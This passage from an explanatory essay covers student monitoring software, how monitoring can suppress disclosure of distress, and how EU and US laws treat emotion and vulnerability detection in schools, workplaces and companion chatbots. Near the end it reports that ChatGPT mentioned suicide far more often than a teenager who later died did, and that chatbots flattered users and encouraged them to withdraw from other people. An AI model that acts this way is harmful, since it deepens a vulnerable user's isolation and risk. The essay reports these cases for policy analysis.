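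In 2023, the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from this kind of monitoring. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of its researchers, told reporters that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, roughly the same as employing one more counsellor. RAND also recommended that schools track what happens to students after an alert, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Without these records, a district can't tell whether its alarms lead to help.

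### Do people say less when they know someone is watching?

Monitoring can also lead students to hide signs of distress. Education Week (2021) reported researchers' warnings that students who fear being watched might avoid looking for information they need. Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal, including questions about her period, on her school laptop when she learned about Gaggle. A counsellor in Vancouver said that Gaggle was good at catching suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but that students found ways around it once they knew it was flagging them.

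Some students use monitoring to ask for help. Near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them through Gaggle. Individual stories like this can't show whether monitoring leads to more or less disclosure overall.

The usual accuracy figures would not reveal a drop in disclosure. Suppose 100 students would write about suicidal thoughts if nobody were monitoring them, and a filter catches 98% of such messages. If 30 of them stop writing about these thoughts once monitoring starts, the filter will find about 69 of the 100, but its measured sensitivity will still be 98% because sensitivity is calculated only from messages that students wrote. Some of the 30 may also lose the chance to confide in a friend online.

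The likely response to an alarm affects how much people have to fear from writing honestly. Some already hide suicidal thoughts to avoid forced hospitalisation. They would have little reason to keep quiet if a chatbot only offered a helpline number, but they might stop confiding in one that could send the police.

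## What may be done with a guess that someone is distressed or vulnerable?

A company that can tell when its users are struggling could offer them help, or it could choose that moment to sell them something. Laws in Europe and the United States have begun to distinguish between these uses. European law also treats inferences based on faces differently from those based on words.

### Vulnerability and distress

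Distress is a state a person is in now, whereas vulnerability is a greater likelihood of harm in a given situation. A man who gave up gambling last year may be cheerful when a betting company offers him a free bet, but accepting it is much more likely to harm him than it would be to harm most people. A woman crying over a missed flight is distressed, but the free bet may be no more dangerous to her than on any other day. The man's vulnerability is specific to the situation, since an advertisement for shoes poses no special risk to him.

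A distress detector would miss the gambler, however well it read his face. To find him, a company would need other information, such as his betting history.

There are several ways to infer vulnerability. Age-prediction software estimates whether a user is a child, for example from their face or the way they type. Age doesn't show how a child feels, but it is relevant to vulnerability because some products harm children more easily than adults. A chatbot company can look for signs of emotional reliance, such as a user who talks to the chatbot for hours every night and writes that nobody else understands them. A call centre can analyse the pitch, loudness and pace of a caller's voice to estimate whether the caller is anxious or angry.

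In this kind of voice analysis, the company makes a reverse inference from an unsteady voice to anxiety, then assumes that anxious callers are more likely to agree to something that harms them. Researchers could test the inference by asking callers how they felt, but to test the assumption they would have to find out which callers came to harm.

### Protection and exploitation

Suppose an energy company's software flags a caller as anxious about her bill. The company could tell its agent to slow down and offer her a payment plan, or to press her to sign an expensive contract before she has time to think. Both uses rely on the same inference, so making it more accurate would help the company do either.

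Exploitation can also be profitable with quite inaccurate guesses. Suppose an advertisement for a diet product persuades 3% of people who feel insecure and 1% of everyone else. If only 16% of the people a program flags as insecure really are, the advertisement will persuade about 1.3% of those flagged, roughly a third more than the usual 1%. Five out of six flags are wrong, but the advertiser gains because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs almost nothing. The same program would be much less useful to a counsellor who had to phone everyone it flagged.

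In the best-known case, the newspaper The Australian reported in May 2017 on a leaked Facebook document about young users in Australia and New Zealand. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could identify when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not let advertisers target people by their emotional state and that the analysis used anonymous, combined data.

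In 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, made the stronger allegation to a US Senate subcommittee that the company had shared such information with advertisers. She gave the example of showing beauty products to girls who had just deleted a selfie. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her testimony as false.

### What the EU bans at work and in education

Since February 2025, the European Union's 2024 AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, fines for breaking the Act's bans can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

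Lawmakers gave two reasons in Recital 44, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. The first was "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person. They listed the main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues set out in 2019. The second reason was that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor, so an employee who doesn't want a camera to analyse her face may find it hard to refuse.

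In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which cite an article about Barrett and colleagues' review, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. This includes faces, voices, posture, heartbeats and the way someone types, but not the words they write.

The limit to biometric data does not appear in the article that contains the ban, which refers only to "AI systems to infer emotions". The Commission takes the limit from the Act's definition of "emotion recognition system", partly to keep the rules consistent. Recital 44 supports this reading because it refers to biometric data, but the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently.

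The definition also separates a movement from an emotion, much as a FACS coder does. Detecting that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy is. Recital 18 excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". This fits the evidence only partly, because pain is also an emotional experience. The recital's examples of emotions include happiness, sadness, anger and shame, but not fear or distress. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret "emotion" broadly.

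The table shows how the Commission's interpretation applies to particular systems.

| System | Treatment under the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| A call centre tracks anger in its employees' voices | Banned |
| A call centre tracks anger in its customers' voices | Lawful, but high-risk |
| A university infers students' interest from their faces | Banned |
| A language app infers a learner's emotions, and no school requires its use | Lawful, but high-risk |
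| An employer infers emotions from how employees type | Banned |
| A program infers emotion from the words of an article | Not emotion recognition |
| A camera detects that a driver is tired | Not emotion recognition |
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | Not emotion recognition |

The medical exception is narrow. The Commission writes that systems intended to detect burnout or depression at work or in education remain prohibited, and that employers may not monitor general stress levels on health grounds. For therapeutic uses, the exception covers only certified medical devices. It does allow emotion recognition that helps autistic employees or students.

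An employer may also measure anxiety where it creates a specific danger, such as when someone is operating dangerous machinery. The employer could not then use the same data to judge the person's performance. The safety exception is for protecting life and health, so an employer could not use it to look for nervous employees who might be stealing.

### Emotion recognition in other places

Outside work and education, the Act usually permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, so it must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force that July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They now apply to stand-alone systems, including most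 emotion recognition, from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment did not delay the existing bans or most of the Act's transparency duties, which have applied since August 2026. A supermarket that uses cameras to infer shoppers' emotions must therefore already tell them, but its system does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

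Critics think this approach is too permissive. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, calls it a "dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle" to admit serious scientific doubts about emotion recognition and then ban it only in limited settings. According to Biometric Update, the American privacy group EPIC urged the Dutch data protection authority to either allow no exceptions to the ban or interpret them narrowly, citing a "complete lack of scientific evidence that these systems work". That is an overstatement, because studies have found real but weak links between faces and reported feelings. But EPIC's conclusion doesn't depend on a complete lack of evidence.

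Caso has a good point about consistency. If expressions vary too much for an employer to infer an employee's anger, they also vary too much for a shop to infer a customer's. Differences in power could explain why the law is stricter at work, but a border guard has at least as much power over an asylum seeker as a manager has over an employee.

Several respondents to a public consultation asked for a ban in sensitive settings such as migration. The European Commission replied in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that it saw no immediate need for one, because there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules failed to protect people's rights. But those rules had not started to apply, and they have since been postponed, so nobody will be able to gather that evidence before December 2027.

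### When it is illegal to exploit a vulnerability

A separate part of the AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, whatever kind of data they use. The ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system's purpose or effect is to distort the person's behaviour substantially, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a mental health chatbot that exploits users' intellectual disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

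These grounds mostly describe groups that people belong to, while distress detectors estimate how someone feels at the moment. Temporary unemployment may count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. This ban might protect a man if a chatbot company exploited his despair after he lost his job, but probably not if his despair came from a divorce, unless he also belonged to a protected group.

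A company that exploits loneliness could still break the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation, but only if its system uses subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. Timing an honest advertisement for the moment when someone feels worst might not qualify.

Whether the practice alleged against Facebook would be prohibited depends largely on the harm. Teenagers are protected because of their age, but an advertisement for lipstick is unlikely to cause significant harm, while one for a dangerous diet pill might. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know to be minors, even if the advertisements cause no harm.

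### Laws that require chatbots to respond

Some American states require companies to look for distress. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) imposes a similar duty. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a published protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must direct the user to a crisis service.

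From July 2027, operators will also have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This number will be hard to interpret, because if it doubles, more users may be in crisis or the operator may have lowered its threshold for making a referral. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not require operators to report false alarms or estimate how many crises they missed.

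Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A user whose crisis went unnoticed has much more reason to sue than one who saw an unnecessary helpline number, so operators have an incentive to set low thresholds. Low thresholds are reasonable when a false alarm only produces a helpline message.

California has since required a stronger response for children. In September 2026, the governor signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could face legal liability if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the law.

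A false alarm can now do more harm, because a parent may learn about a private conversation or confront a child who was only writing a story. Operators still have a legal reason to avoid missing real distress, so they may send many such alerts.

According to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office (2026), ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Raine, six times as often as he did. If this is right, better detection would not have been the main remedy in his case. The bill therefore also dealt with what chatbots say, including flattery and encouragement to withdraw from other people.

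Protecting children also affects adults' privacy. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Determining ages means collecting information about millions of adults to find the children, while applying the protections to everyone limits adults who don't need them.

An Illinois law from August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI mainly for administrative and supporting tasks, but not to detect a client's emotions or mental state. California, by contrast, requires chatbot operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts in what users type, although a therapist would be far better placed than an operator to notice when the software is wrong.

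One reason for this difference is that a therapist is already paying attention to the client, while a chatbot user may have nobody paying attention. In therapy, the software may therefore add little and could distract the therapist from what the client is saying. But the Illinois law also prevents therapists from using a program that might notice something they missed, even if the client wants them to.

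The EU's AI Act has no comparable duty for chatbots to look for suicidal users. In its 2026 report, the Commission wrote that most self-help chatbots would not count as high-risk unless they used emotion recognition, but that those claiming to treat a condition would have to meet medical device rules. The Commission plans to monitor self-help chatbots before proposing any change.

### A school that wants both cameras and text monitoring

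Suppose a secondary school in the EU is worried about suicide after a pupil's death. It wants cameras that flag pupils who look distressed and software that searches their writing on school laptops for signs of self-harm.

The cameras would almost certainly be illegal. They would infer emotion from pupils' faces in an educational institution, so the school would need an exception. It could argue that preventing suicide is a safety reason, since safety includes protecting life. But the Commission wants the exception to be used only where strictly necessary, for a limited time and on a limited scale, and where nothing less intrusive would work. Filming every pupil all year would be hard to justify when the school could hire a counsellor. The Commission also specifically rules out detecting depression in schools.

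The school could not avoid the ban by relabelling the output. Cameras that only counted frowns would fall outside the definition, but not if staff used the count to find unhappy pupils. Cameras that flagged tired pupils would be a harder case, because fatigue is not an emotion under the Act, but the school might want to know about it mainly as a sign of depression.

On the Commission's reading, the text software falls outside the ban because it analyses words. It probably wouldn't be high-risk either, unless the school also used it for something on the Act's high-risk list, such as detecting cheating in exams. EU data protection law would still apply, and it is especially strict about health information, which probably includes a note that a pupil may be suicidal.

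Whether the software is legal can depend on a small technical choice. If a girl types an essay about feeling hopeless, the software is allowed to analyse her words, but any part of it that infers distress from her pauses and typing rhythm is banned.

California's SB 243 would apply to neither system, because neither is a companion chatbot, but it could apply if the school gave pupils a chatbot to confide in. A different law in the September 2026 package may protect pupils. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that families will be able to opt out of school laptops, which would also end any monitoring of their children on those laptops.

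### Is the difference between faces and words justified?

One argument for the difference is that what pupils write, like what chatbot users type, is usually better evidence of distress than a facial expression.

Pupils also have more control over what they write than over what a camera records. A boy who knows that the school reads his work can keep his worries out of it. Cameras would monitor his face all day, even when he was trying not to show anything, and would also record everyone who sat near him.

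This control is limited, however. Pupils have to write essays, and often must do so on the school's laptops. They may forget about the monitoring or not understand how much it covers. The school has as much power over them when it reads their messages as when it films their faces, so Recital 44's argument about unequal power applies to both systems.

Text can also reveal much more than a face, as it did in the student documents the Vancouver school district accidentally released. A camera might only produce a wrong label such as "sad", which would tell a teacher very little. If privacy were the only concern, a law that restricted face reading more than text monitoring could be giving more protection to the less revealing data.

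Consent would not solve this in a school, because EU data protection law requires it to be freely given, and pupils may worry about what teachers will think if they refuse. Parents could consent for younger children, but they may be the people from whom the child most wants privacy. An adult who installs a distress detector on her own phone can give more meaningful consent, provided she knows what happens after an alarm and can switch the detector off without losing anything else.

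Even valid consent covers only what the person agreed to. Someone who tells a chatbot that she is lonely may be happy for it to suggest a support group, but not for the company to sell that information to a dating site. Rules that limit data to its original purpose address such misuse more directly than rules about faces or words. The bill that became Adam's Law included restrictions on advertising and on selling or sharing data, according to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office. Such limits let a company use an inference to protect someone but make it harder to profit from it.

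If cameras became good at recognising distress, the scientific reason for the EU's ban would weaken, but the privacy reason would become stronger because a pupil could no longer keep her feelings to herself. When a machine is often wrong about her feelings, she can ignore or dispute its results.
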